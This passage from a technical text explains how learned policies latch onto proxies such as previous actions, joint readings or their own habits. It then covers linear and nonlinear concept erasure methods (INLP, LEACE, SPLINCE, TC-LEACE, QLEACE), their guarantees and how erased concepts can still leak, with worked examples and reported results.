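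Their remedy changes the network's representation rather than its inputs. An encoder turns the two frames into a representation $e_t$, and a decoder turns $e_t$ into the action $a_t$. A third network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action $a_{t-1}$, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail.

If the adversary received only $e_t$, the encoder would have to remove everything related to the previous action. That would also remove most of what predicts the current one, since the two are usually almost the same. Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary the correct current action as well. The encoder then maximises

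$$H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, a_t)$$

which is the uncertainty about the previous action that remains for somebody who knows both the representation and the current action. A representation that says "brake now" costs nothing, because the adversary already has that fact. A representation that says "the driver was braking a moment ago" is costly at the moment the light turns green, when the current action no longer gives it away. The researchers also add an *information bottleneck*, a penalty on the total amount of information that passes through $e_t$.

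| Robot | One frame | Two frames | Two frames, with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2150 | 2348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1250 | 1336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1296 | 2428 |

The figures are average total rewards over five training runs. Withholding the earlier frame prevented copying but made five of the six robots perform worse, because it removed information about speed. Keeping both frames and removing only the excess information improved performance on all six, though only slightly on Humanoid. The mask search of de Haan and colleagues scored lower than this method on all four robots where it could run, and its score on Hopper was 145.

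Further measurements on Hopper suggest that the adversary removed information about the previous action from the policy's representation, as intended. Given an ordinary policy's representation and the current action, a fresh network could predict the previous action with an error of 0.38 (in thousandths). When the policy was trained with the adversary alone, the error was 5.97, no better than the 5.00 the network reached using only the current action. The policy's error in predicting the expert's next action also rose, from 0.89 to 9.48, yet its reward more than doubled. Wen and colleagues report that the improvement was not significant when the policies worked from images, so it is unclear how well the method suits robots that rely on cameras.

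### Habits that create their own proxies

In the examples so far, the misleading correlation came from the expert's behaviour. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no expert, but its own behaviour can produce such a correlation. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits* and illustrate it with a maze.

The agent receives a green or purple signal at the entrance, then has to walk to the far end and enter the goal of the same colour. The reward is +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. The environment withholds the signal after the first step. Once the agent has settled on one path for green and another for purple, it can follow the path it is on without remembering the signal, because its location reveals which signal it received.

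The expected reward for reaching the green goal then depends on how the agent got there. An agent that followed its habits certainly received the green signal, while an agent that somebody sets down there may have received either:

$$R(\text{at green goal}) = +1, \qquad R(do(\text{at green goal})) = \pm 1$$

Suau and colleagues define policy confounding as this kind of mismatch, either in rewards or in what happens next. An engineer who looked for proxies before training would not find this one, because it appears only as the policy settles. An agent that still wanders at random can be anywhere after either signal.

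To break it, the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from the current policy's experiences, could no longer choose the correct goal. Their scores on the ice had at first risen with their training scores, and fell only once the agents committed to fixed routes. Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from a store of older experiences, performed optimally with and without ice. When the researchers cut the store from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, the DQN agents also got worse.

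Replacing a fifth of the PPO agent's actions with random ones, which gave it more varied experience, protected it in this maze but not in another where it had to collect a key before opening a door. All the environments were small grids, and Suau and colleagues leave open how often the problem arises in realistic environments.

### Robots without joint readings

Robot policies usually receive camera images and *proprioception*, the robot's readings of its own joint angles or hand position. These readings are precise, and when the demonstrations vary little, they nearly determine the next action. For example, if a cup is always in the same place, a policy can learn to close the gripper at a fixed position without using the image.

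In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained robot policy, on five real tasks with and without proprioceptive readings, and then moved the objects. When the table height changed, average success was 0% with the readings and 85% without them. When the objects shifted horizontally, it was 6% with the readings and 64% without them. Removing the readings made almost no difference under the training conditions.

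One of the tasks was to pick up a pen and put it in a holder. All 300 demonstrations took place at a table height of 80 cm. Given the readings and one ordinary wrist camera, the policy succeeded in all 30 trials at that height and in none at 72 or 90 cm. The researchers then kept the readings but shifted them by the change in table height, and the policy succeeded in all 60 trials at the new heights. Since they changed nothing else, the readings must have caused the failure.

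Zhao and colleagues state two conditions for their method. The policy has to output relative movements of the hand, such as "two centimetres down", and the cameras have to show everything relevant to the task. They usually met the camera condition with two wide-angle cameras, above and below the gripper. On the pen task, the cameras and relative actions do not explain the gain by themselves, because the baseline had both and still scored zero. In the same comparison with two other policy designs, both scored 0% with the readings when the height changed, and 93% and 87% without them. For folding a shirt and fetching a bottle from a refrigerator, wide-angle cameras did not fit the robots, so both versions used ordinary ones. Removing the readings raised success under horizontal shifts from 18% to 83% on the shirt and from 12% to 78% on the bottle.

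Both conditions mattered, as further trials on the pen task showed. Without joint readings, policies that output absolute positions or any kind of joint angle still worked at the training position, but scored zero after every shift. A policy with absolute actions would have to output coordinates that never occurred in training. Relative joint angles fail for a different reason: the same turn of the elbow moves the hand differently depending on the arm's posture, and the policy no longer receives the posture. The cameras had the following effect:

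| Joint readings | Wrist cameras | Overhead camera | Success at new heights | Success with the holder moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Two wide-angle | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| No | None | Yes | 22% | 13% |
| No | One ordinary | Yes | 87% | 27% |
| No | Two wide-angle | Yes | 98% | 58% |
| No | Two wide-angle | No | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, removing the overhead camera raised success at a table height of 100 cm from 0% to 100%. The overhead camera shows where things are in the room, so it can partly replace the position readings that the researchers had already removed. Zhao and colleagues describe the problem more cautiously, as images that differ from those in training. Removing the camera worked because the wrist cameras move with the hand and, in this task, show everything the controller needs.

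Keeping the readings and varying the data helped less than removing them. Adding random noise of up to 5 cm to the height reading brought success at new heights to 63%, and collecting demonstrations at heights from 75 to 84 cm brought it to only 12%. That range did not include the two test heights, so a wider one might have done better. But policies without joint readings could need further training for a new background, and in two-armed robots the idle arm occasionally moved when its surroundings looked unfamiliar.

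### A humanoid that reached with the wrong hand

Removing joint readings does not hide a robot's posture if its cameras show its arms. In *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, Jung and Park (2026) studied a simulated humanoid that had to pick up an apple and put it on a plate, and could use either hand. Its policy, based on the pretrained model GR00T N1.5, received images and joint positions.

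In the first set of demonstrations, the robot started in one pose when the apple was on the left, another when it was on the right, and either one when it was in the centre. The starting pose indicated which hand to use. Policies trained on these data succeeded in only 5.8% of trials across six test poses, or 14.2% with wrist cameras added.

Jung and Park improved performance by changing the training data and keeping the inputs the same. They collected a new set of 304 episodes, compared with 306 before, from eight starting poses, each with apples on both sides. Success rose to 63.3%, and to 72.5% with wrist cameras. The new data both covered more poses and broke the link between pose and apple position, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed. One pose still had a success rate of only 30%, which rose to 75% after they added two starting poses near it.

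Even after this, one pose often made the robot reach with its right hand for an apple on its left. To find the cause, the researchers compared it with a similar pose that did not, and found that the right arm differed mainly at two joints. From the original pose, the robot used its right hand in 7 of 8 attempts. When the researchers replaced those two joint angles with the ones from the harmless pose, it did so in 0 of 4. Replacing two other joint angles instead had no effect, and the robot used its right hand in all 9 attempts. Copying the original pose's two angles into the harmless pose raised right-hand use from 0 of 12 attempts to 7 of 7.

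These counts are small, but the swaps worked in both directions and had a control, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The swap moved the simulated arm itself, which changed the camera images along with the joint readings, so these results do not show that the readings were responsible. Blanking the right wrist camera reduced right-hand attempts for apples on the left from 97.1% to 40.5%, so at least part of the influence came through vision. Blanking both wrist cameras cut success to 20%, although blanked images were also unlike anything in training.

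Policies trained without wrist cameras from the start are a fairer test of exclusion. Across all 17 starting poses, they succeeded less often than policies with the cameras (61.5% against 76.8%). At the faulty pose, they succeeded more often (85% against 60%) and reached across with the wrong hand less often (6% against 33%). The cameras provided useful information about the apple but also a misleading cue about which hand to use. Jung and Park tested one task, one robot and one family of policies, so the balance could be different elsewhere.

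### The conditions for success

Withholding an input improved these controllers when the remaining inputs were sufficient for the task and contained no adequate proxy for the withheld one. Pong without the printed number met both conditions. The ball and paddles determine the right move. A policy that receives two successive frames might infer its last action from the paddle's motion, but that is harder than reading a digit. A policy learns to rely on a proxy instead of the real causes only if the proxy is accurate and easy enough to use.

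The two conditions often conflict, because inputs that suffice for a task tend to contain proxies too. The HalfCheetah controller needed two frames to estimate its speed, and those frames also revealed its last action. No choice of whole frames could satisfy both conditions, so Wen and colleagues had to filter the representation. The pen task was easier because its designers could choose the sensors and the actions together. When movements are relative and the cameras move with the hand, the robot does not need the table's height.

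The usual measures of success, how well a policy predicts the expert or repeats the demonstrated task, do not reliably reveal either condition. Policies that were better at predicting the expert played Pong worse and drove worse in Grand Theft Auto. With the table at a height of 80 cm, the pen policy succeeded in all 30 trials with its joint readings and all 30 without them, and the difference appeared only when the table was moved.

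## What does linear concept erasure guarantee?

As with job applications, deleting the most obvious words from a biography does not hide a person's gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained classifiers to predict people's professions from short biographies, after deleting all names and pronouns. For each profession, they measured the gap between the classifiers' success rates for women and men. These gaps still had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of women in the profession.

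*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) left the biographies unchanged and removed gender from the vectors that represented them, which lowered the correlation from 0.896 to 0.425. The method is a form of *concept erasure*, which changes a representation so that a stated class of predictors can no longer recover a concept from it. It requires examples labelled with the concept, but not a list of the words that reveal it.

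Most erasure methods only try to stop linear predictors from recovering the concept. This covers a large share of practical cases, because the last layer of a classifier is usually linear. We can also describe mathematically exactly what erasure achieves against linear predictors.

### Removing one direction at a time

The method in *Null It Out* is *iterative null-space projection*, or INLP. The null space of a probe is the set of vectors for which its weighted sum is zero. To erase gender, INLP repeats the following steps:

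1. Train a linear probe to predict gender from the representations.
2. Project every representation onto the probe's null space, by removing its component along the probe's weights.
3. Train a new probe on the projected representations.
4. If the new probe does better than always guessing the more common gender, project again.

One projection makes the original probe useless, because its weighted sum becomes zero for every input. A new probe can often still succeed, because several directions may each carry part of the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on GloVe, a collection of vectors for single words. At first, a linear classifier could perfectly distinguish male-associated words from female-associated ones. After 35 rounds of projection, its accuracy was 49.3%.

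Ten rounds of INLP, which learns directions from data and removes them, reduced the accuracy to 54.4%. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", reduced it only to 80.7%.

For a concept with two classes, each round removes one dimension and anything else the representation stored along it. The vectors also get shorter, and *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that they eventually shrink to zero if the projections continue. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 probes on biographies represented by BERT, an early language model. The typical gap between the success rates for men and women fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy in classifying the 28 professions also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%.

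Many of these rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) repeated the word-vector tests with a single projection that removed the direction between the average male and female vectors. This projection hid gender from linear predictors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the relations between other words less.

### Why equal means are enough

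*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that a single projection can be enough. Let $X$ be the representation and $Z$ the concept. A linear predictor outputs $b + w^{\top}X$, and a loss function measures how bad its outputs are. A loss is *convex* if replacing several predictions with their average never increases the average loss. Squared error and the logistic loss that most probes use are convex, but the number of wrong guesses is not.

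The representation *linearly guards* the concept if, under every convex loss, no linear predictor does better than the best constant guess. Belrose and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to each of two simpler conditions:

- All classes of $Z$ have the same mean representation.
- Every component of $X$ has zero covariance with $Z$.

We can show that equal class means imply guardedness by replacing each person's representation with the mean for their class. Any linear predictor then gives each person the average of its original outputs for that class, which cannot increase the average loss because the loss is convex. If the classes share a mean, everyone gets the same output, so the predictor's original loss was no lower than that of some constant guess.

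Conversely, if the means differ, adding a small weight along their difference to the best constant predictor lowers the logistic loss, so the concept is not guarded.

The condition on covariance says the same thing in another form. If $Z$ is 1 for a share $p$ of the examples and 0 for the rest, with class means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X, Z) = p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Applying a linear map $P$ to the activations changes this covariance to $P\operatorname{Cov}(X,Z)$, so $P$ guards the concept exactly when $P\operatorname{Cov}(X,Z) = 0$. For a concept with two classes, $P$ only has to remove one direction, the difference between the class means. INLP instead removes the direction of the probe's weights. The two directions usually differ when the coordinates of $X$ are correlated, so one round of INLP may not be enough.

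### Changing the representation as little as possible

Many maps satisfy this condition, including one that replaces every representation with zeros. Belrose and colleagues derived the one that changes the representation least, and called it LEACE, for *least-squares concept erasure*:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}} W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

- $x$ is the representation of one example, and $\mathbb{E}[X]$ is the mean over all examples.
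- $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the covariance between the representation and the concept.
- $W$ is the whitening matrix. It rescales and mixes the activations so that they all have variance 1 and no two are correlated. It equals $(\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$, where $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the activations.
- $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that covary with the concept.
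- The superscript $+$ marks a pseudoinverse, a version of the matrix inverse that also works when some directions have no variance. $W^{+}$ therefore undoes the whitening.

The formula centres and whitens the representation, picks out the part that covaries with the concept, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. It needs the concept's labels for fitting but not for later use. For a two-class concept and an invertible covariance matrix, one can write $c$ for $\Sigma_{XZ}$ and simplify the formula to

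$$r(x) = x - \frac{c^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}(x - \mathbb{E}[X])}{c^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}c}\;c$$

The fraction is the score of a linear probe with weights proportional to $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}c$, where $c$ is the difference between the class means. This score determines how much LEACE subtracts, but LEACE subtracts along $c$. The projection is *oblique* because points do not move at right angles to the line or plane on which they land.

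A small example from the paper, adapted here to job applicants, shows the effect. The first activation is an applicant's experience, $+1$ or $-1$. The second is the sum of experience and gender, where gender is $+1$ for men and $-1$ for women. The four combinations of experience and gender are equally common, so the two are unrelated.

| Applicant | Original | After LEACE | After one round of INLP |
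|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced man | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Experienced woman | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Inexperienced man | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| Inexperienced woman | (−1, −2) | (−1, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) |
| **Mean for men** | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| **Mean for women** | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) |

The covariance with gender is $c = (0, 1)$, and the probe's score is the second activation minus the first, which equals gender exactly. LEACE subtracts this score from the second activation. Men and women then have the same mean activations, and the information about experience is intact.

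INLP starts with the same probe, whose weights are $(-1, 1)$, but removes the component along those weights. The means still differ, so a new probe can recover some information about gender. A second round removes the only remaining direction, which leaves $(0, 0)$ for every applicant and erases experience along with gender.

An orthogonal projection along $c$ would also guard gender, by setting the second activation to zero, but it would move the points by an average squared distance of 2, compared with 1 for LEACE. LEACE moves them less because it keeps the part of the second activation that can be predicted from experience.

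"Least change" means the smallest value of this average squared distance among all maps that multiply by a matrix, add a constant, and remove the covariance with the concept. Belrose and colleagues proved that LEACE is optimal no matter how much weight the distance gives to each activation, because it changes each activation only as much as it must to remove that covariance.

LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech from one layer of BERT. INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, and a probe could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing the most common one. Belrose and colleagues then applied LEACE at every layer of larger language models, fitting the erasers in order from the first layer to the last because each eraser changes the data that later layers receive.

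Erasing linear information about parts of speech raised the loss of LLaMA 7B, a model that predicts the next piece of a text, from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Orthogonal projections with the same linear guarantee raised it to 3.24, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. Linear predictors were equally unable to recover parts of speech after either kind of erasure, so the extra loss under orthogonal projection probably comes from damage to other information.

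### Equal means can hide different classes

Linear guardedness equalises class means, but two classes can have the same mean and very different distributions. Suppose a representation has a single activation, and half the examples belong to class A and half to class B. The activation is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability in class A, and $-3$ or $+3$ with equal probability in class B. Both means are zero, so the activation has no covariance with the class and LEACE would leave the data unchanged.

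To check the guarantee, code class A as 0 and class B as 1. The best constant guess is 1/2, with an expected squared error of 1/4. A predictor that adds a slope $w$ outputs $1/2 + wx$, and its error is

$$\frac{1}{4} + 5w^2$$

Any slope makes it worse. A steeper slope improves the prediction at $+3$ but does as much harm at $-3$.

But the absolute value of the activation separates the classes perfectly. Even the rule "guess B if the activation is greater than 2" is right 75% of the time, because it classifies all of class A and half of class B correctly. This rule applies a single threshold to a linear score, but the theorem does not cover it because accuracy is not a convex loss.

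Linear guardedness ensures that any weighted sum of the activations has the same average in both classes, but decisions based on that sum can still be unfair. For example, if an employer uses the sum as a score and accepts everyone above 2, it could accept half of class B and nobody from class A.

*Null It Out* instead defines a representation as guarded when no linear classifier can be more accurate than always guessing the more common class. By that definition, the representation in this example is not guarded. A representation can also be guarded by this definition but not by the other. Suppose 90% of applicants are men, and a probe correctly gives some applicants a 20% chance of being women. The probe still predicts "man" for everyone, so it gains no accuracy, but its probabilities are better than giving everyone the same 10% chance.

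*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee doesn't cover the AUC either, the ranking measure used for medical images above. For example, one class might always have the value 0, while the other is $-1$ two-thirds of the time and $+2$ otherwise. Both means are 0, but the second class has the lower value in two-thirds of pairs with one example from each class.

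Equal means are not enough to stop more flexible predictors. Quirke and Belrose (2025) proved in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* that predictors using squares and products of activations fail when the classes also have equal covariance matrices. In the example, the average square is 1 for class A and 9 for class B, so these predictors can still tell the classes apart. Other nonlinear models can also recover an erased concept. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) showed in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that even a linear classifier can do so indirectly if it chooses among several classes.

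### New data and smaller groups

Engineers have to estimate the means and covariances from a sample. LEACE makes the class means equal on that sample, but He and colleagues note that this does not automatically hold for unseen data. *Null It Out* assumes that the fitting sample is large and comes from the same distribution as the data the system will be used on.

An idealised calculation shows how much the sample size can matter. Suppose each of two classes forms a Gaussian cloud in 1,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres 2 apart. The best linear probe is right 84% of the time. An eraser that used the true class means would reduce this to 50%.

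Suppose engineers know the shape of the clouds but estimate their means from 1,000 examples per class. Each coordinate of the estimated difference between the means is slightly wrong, but the errors add up over 1,000 coordinates, so the eraser removes a noticeably wrong direction. The best linear probe on new data would still be right about 72% of the time. With 100,000 examples per class, that would fall to about 53%.

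Even with unlimited data, the guarantee applies to the population as a whole, not to groups within it. In an example from Ravfogel and colleagues, gender is guarded across a set of biographies, but a linear probe can still recover it among the nurses. They therefore trained each INLP probe on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the same kind of biographies. It reduced the typical gap between the success rates for men and women from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the profession classifier to the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap grew to 0.158. LEACE prevented linear predictors from using gender overall, at least on the fitting data, but success rates within a profession could still differ by gender.

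### Preserving what the task needs

Erasing a concept also removes task information that lies along the same direction. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this with tweets labelled by sentiment and by whether the author wrote in African American or Standard American English. When both dialects were equally common among positive tweets, erasing dialect lowered sentiment accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of positive tweets were in African American English, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from the classifier using dialect as a shortcut for sentiment, which the erasure was meant to prevent.

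LEACE keeps the overall change small but does not take the task into account. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, therefore added a second condition. Their method, SPLINCE, looks for the smallest change that satisfies both

$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\,\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY}$$

where $Y$ is the task label and $\Sigma_{XY}$ its covariance with the representation. The map eliminates the direction that covaries with the concept and leaves unchanged the one that covaries with the task. This is impossible if the two directions coincide, because a map cannot send a vector to zero and also preserve it.

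In the job applicant example, suppose past managers hired everyone except inexperienced women, and let $Y$ be $+1$ for a hire and $-1$ for a rejection. The original activations have covariances of $(0.5, 1)$ with $Y$, and LEACE changes these to $(0.5, 0.5)$. To meet the extra condition, SPLINCE restores the second covariance to $1$ by setting the second activation to twice the applicant's experience. This gives activations of $(1, 2)$ for experienced applicants and $(-1, -2)$ for the others. Men and women still have the same mean, but the average squared change is 2, compared with 1 for LEACE.

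Half of the second activation's original covariance with hiring came from gender. SPLINCE replaced that half with extra emphasis on experience. Whether this helps depends on whether the employer wants to keep the old relationship as strong as it was, since some of that strength came from discrimination.

The two erased versions also contain the same information, because both depend only on experience. A classifier trained afresh on the SPLINCE version could compensate by halving its weight on the second activation. Holstege and colleagues proved more generally that SPLINCE and LEACE lead to the same predictions if the last linear layer is refitted without a penalty on large weights. SPLINCE can therefore help when the later layers are left unchanged, or when refitting penalises large weights.

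Nor does preserving the task's signal protect the concept within each task class. He and colleagues proved that the two aims conflict whenever the concept and the task are associated. Suppose men and women had the same mean representation among those hired, and also among those rejected. The difference between their overall means would then be

$$(\text{share of men hired} - \text{share of women hired}) \times (\text{mean of hired} - \text{mean of rejected})$$

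Overall guardedness requires this product to be zero. If men and women were hired at different rates, the means of hired and rejected applicants would have to be equal, so no linear predictor could distinguish them better than a constant guess. He et al. propose a variant of LEACE that equalises the means within each task class instead, which leaves in place whatever the task label itself reveals about the concept.

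Managers hired all the male applicants and half the female applicants. After either LEACE or SPLINCE, the hired women all have an experience value of $+1$, while the hired men average 0. A linear probe fitted only to those hired could therefore still recover some information about gender.

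## How can an erased concept still be recovered?

Linear erasure ensures that every weighted sum of the activations has the same average for men and women. Someone may still be able to recover gender by combining the activations nonlinearly, or by using them with other information about each applicant. A classifier that uses the erased representations can also combine them nonlinearly, so its outputs may reveal gender.

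### Classifiers with more than two answers

Suppose an employer erases gender from the representations of job applicants, then trains a linear classifier to assign each applicant to a job. Whether someone who sees only the assignments can work out the applicants' gender depends on how many jobs there are, as *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel et al.) shows.

If there are only two jobs, such as sales and support, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations and assigns everyone above a threshold to sales. The only informative ways to guess gender from the assignments are to guess that people in sales are men and people in support are women, or the reverse. Either guess applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the activations, so if no rule of that kind can predict gender from the representation, gender can't be predicted from the assignments either.

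The paper turns this into a bound for the case where men and women are equally common. Let $p_m$ and $p_w$ be the shares of men and women who go to sales. The guess "sales means man" is then right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_m - p_w}{2}$$

If no threshold rule beats a coin flip by more than one percentage point, the two shares can differ by at most two points.

This condition is stricter than what LEACE guarantees. LEACE left the earlier example with activations of $\pm 1$ and $\pm 3$ unchanged, but a two-way classifier with a threshold of 2 would reveal a lot about the class. Ravfogel and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that predictors of the concept can output only two probabilities, one on each side of a threshold. Real erasers only come close to this kind of guardedness. If it held exactly and the classes were equally common, it would be as strong as full independence,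 because a theorem by Cramér and Wold implies that two classes have identical distributions if no threshold rule can separate them better than chance.

With four jobs, equal means are not enough. Suppose the representation has two activations, and the classifier scores each job with weights $(1,1)$ for sales, $(-1,1)$ for finance, $(-1,-1)$ for design and $(1,-1)$ for support. Each applicant gets the job with the highest score.

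| Applicant | Activations | Sales | Finance | Design | Support | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Sales |
| Man | (−1, −1) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Design |
| Woman | (−1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | Finance |
| Woman | (1, −1) | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | Support |

Each of the four department scores averages zero for men and zero for women, as linear guardedness requires. But assigning each person to the department with their highest score is a nonlinear step, and it puts all the men in sales or design and all the women in finance or support, so the assignments reveal gender perfectly. Processing data can help a reader who is limited to linear rules, even though it cannot add information for a reader with unlimited computing power.

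To test this on real data, the researchers erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies with R-LACE, a method that trains a projection to stop a linear predictor from recovering the concept. Classifiers trained to distinguish two professions revealed little about gender across 15 randomly chosen pairs of professions. The researchers then trained classifiers to reveal gender through their answers instead of predicting professions, and four to eight possible answers were enough to recover it almost completely. This shows how much a classifier with several possible answers can leak, but one trained for an ordinary task might leak much less.

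### Leakage within a task class

The information about gender that remained among the hired applicants is an example of what He and colleagues call *conditional leakage*, which is information about the concept beyond what the task label reveals. They distinguish it from *imputation*, which is guessing the concept from the task label alone.

In the main example, a hospital shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can train programs to detect a collapsed lung. The representations may also show whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. In 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, 39% of the images with a collapsed lung also showed a tube, compared with 1% of the others. Predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone gives an AUC of 0.886.

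After the hospital applies LEACE, the representations would pass two common checks. A linear probe for the tube had an AUC of exactly 0.5, or chance, on the data used to fit the eraser, as LEACE guarantees. The strongest attack on new images reached 0.804, lower than the AUC from using the diagnosis alone. But when the researchers gave the attackers the diagnosis and measured how well they could rank images with the same diagnosis by whether a tube was present, the AUC was 0.771.

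| AUC on new images | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

TC-LEACE is the variant that equalises means within each task class. It uses the LEACE formula, but computes the covariance between the representation and the tube's presence separately for images with a collapsed lung and for the rest. It removes at most two directions and applies the same map to every image, so the hospital does not need a diagnosis to use it on new patients.

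The main benefit of TC-LEACE was better diagnosis. It lowered the linear classifier's AUC by only 0.042, compared with 0.176 for LEACE. Most of the loss under LEACE came from comparing treated patients who had a collapsed lung with untreated patients who did not. The classifier distinguished untreated collapsed lungs from images with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube with an AUC of 0.81, but the AUC for treated ones was only 0.61. Patients with tubes are usually ill, so LEACE has to make them look healthier to equalise the overall means.

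TC-LEACE did not reduce leakage within each diagnosis on new images. Nonlinear attacks account for much of the remaining leakage. Some of the rest came from errors in estimating the directions, which arose because very few images showed a tube without a collapsed lung. When the researchers fitted the erasers on the same images they released, a linear attacker scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE.

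A different defence made the leakage worse. It subtracts the average difference between images with and without a tube, which includes the difference between ill and healthy patients. This shifts every patient with a tube towards "healthy", which sets them apart from others with the same diagnosis. Within each diagnosis, a neural network's AUC for detecting a tube was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than with no protection.

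He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, most of them only weakly associated. LEACE left 92% to 97% of the conditional leakage, depending on the network that produced the representations. TC-LEACE reduced the harm to task performance mainly where the association was strong. Across all the pairs, the improvement did not reach the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

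Making the representation fully independent of the concept would not prevent conditional leakage either. Suppose half of all patients have a tube, half have a collapsed lung, and the two are unrelated. A representation that records only whether a patient has exactly one of the two reveals nothing on its own about whether the patient has a tube. But anyone who also knows whether the patient has a collapsed lung can work it out.

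### Adversaries that fall behind

Another approach is adversarial training, which Wen and colleagues used against copycat policies. The encoder learns to keep an adversary from predicting the concept. Because the adversary can be nonlinear, this method seems to offer more protection than linear erasure.

However, an adversary can fail while the concept is still recoverable, because the encoder has changed and the adversary hasn't yet adapted. Suppose the encoder outputs a single number, 1 for men and −1 for women, and the adversary guesses "man" whenever the number is positive. If the encoder adds 5 to every output, the numbers become 6 and 4, and the adversary guesses "man" every time. Its accuracy falls to 50%, but a new adversary with a threshold of 5 would always be right. The old adversary can adjust its threshold, but the encoder can then shift the numbers again, and training may stop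 before the adversary adapts.

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) showed that a classifier trained after the encoder may recover a protected attribute despite adversarial training. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) traces this warning to that paper.

Later methods have not fully solved this problem. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier erasers on BERT models they had fine-tuned for a task. The comparison included Adversarial Scrubbing, a 2021 method that trains the encoder against an adversary. Even with the most effective of the earlier erasers, nonlinear probes could still predict race or gender with accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common class.

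### When quadratic erasure backfires

One could instead extend linear erasure to equalise the covariance matrices of the classes as well as their means. Quirke and Belrose derived a formula, QLEACE, that does this with the smallest average squared change. It applies a different transformation to each class, so it needs the concept's label for every example it changes and can also add information about the class.

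For example, suppose class A has an activation of $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability. In class B, the activation is 0 three-quarters of the time, and $-1$ or $+1$ an eighth of the time each. The classes are equally common. Both means are zero, but the standard deviations are 1 and 0.5. QLEACE brings both to 0.75 by multiplying class A by 0.75 and class B by 1.5:

| | Values before | Values after |
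|---|---|---|
| Class A | −1, 1 | −0.75, 0.75 |
| Class B | −1, 0, 1 | −1.5, 0, 1.5 |

After the erasure, no quadratic predictor can do better than a constant guess under a convex loss. But the classes' values no longer overlap, so a more flexible predictor can identify the class every time, whereas the best possible predictor before the erasure was right only 87.5% of the time.

Quirke and Belrose found a similar effect when they erased class labels from sets of images and trained networks to classify the edited images. They measured difficulty by the area under the learning curve, so lower means easier to learn. On small photographs with rescaled pixels, QLEACE raised the difficulty from 7.14 to 11.41 for a simple network but lowered it from 5.09 to 1.67 for ConvNeXt V2, a modern image network. In other runs, modern networks did badly for about 16 passes through the data, then suddenly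 improved and eventually did better than on the original images.

The researchers call this *backfiring*. They also tried a version that applies the same transformation to every class. It cannot add information about the class, but it leaves some quadratic information in place. A third method optimises the images directly and produces no eraser for new data. The detailed results show backfiring only for QLEACE, although the paper's conclusion attributes it to all the quadratic methods. The broader warning that these methods are unreliable still holds, because classes were often easier to learn after the other two methods than after LEACE.

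### Matching whole distributions

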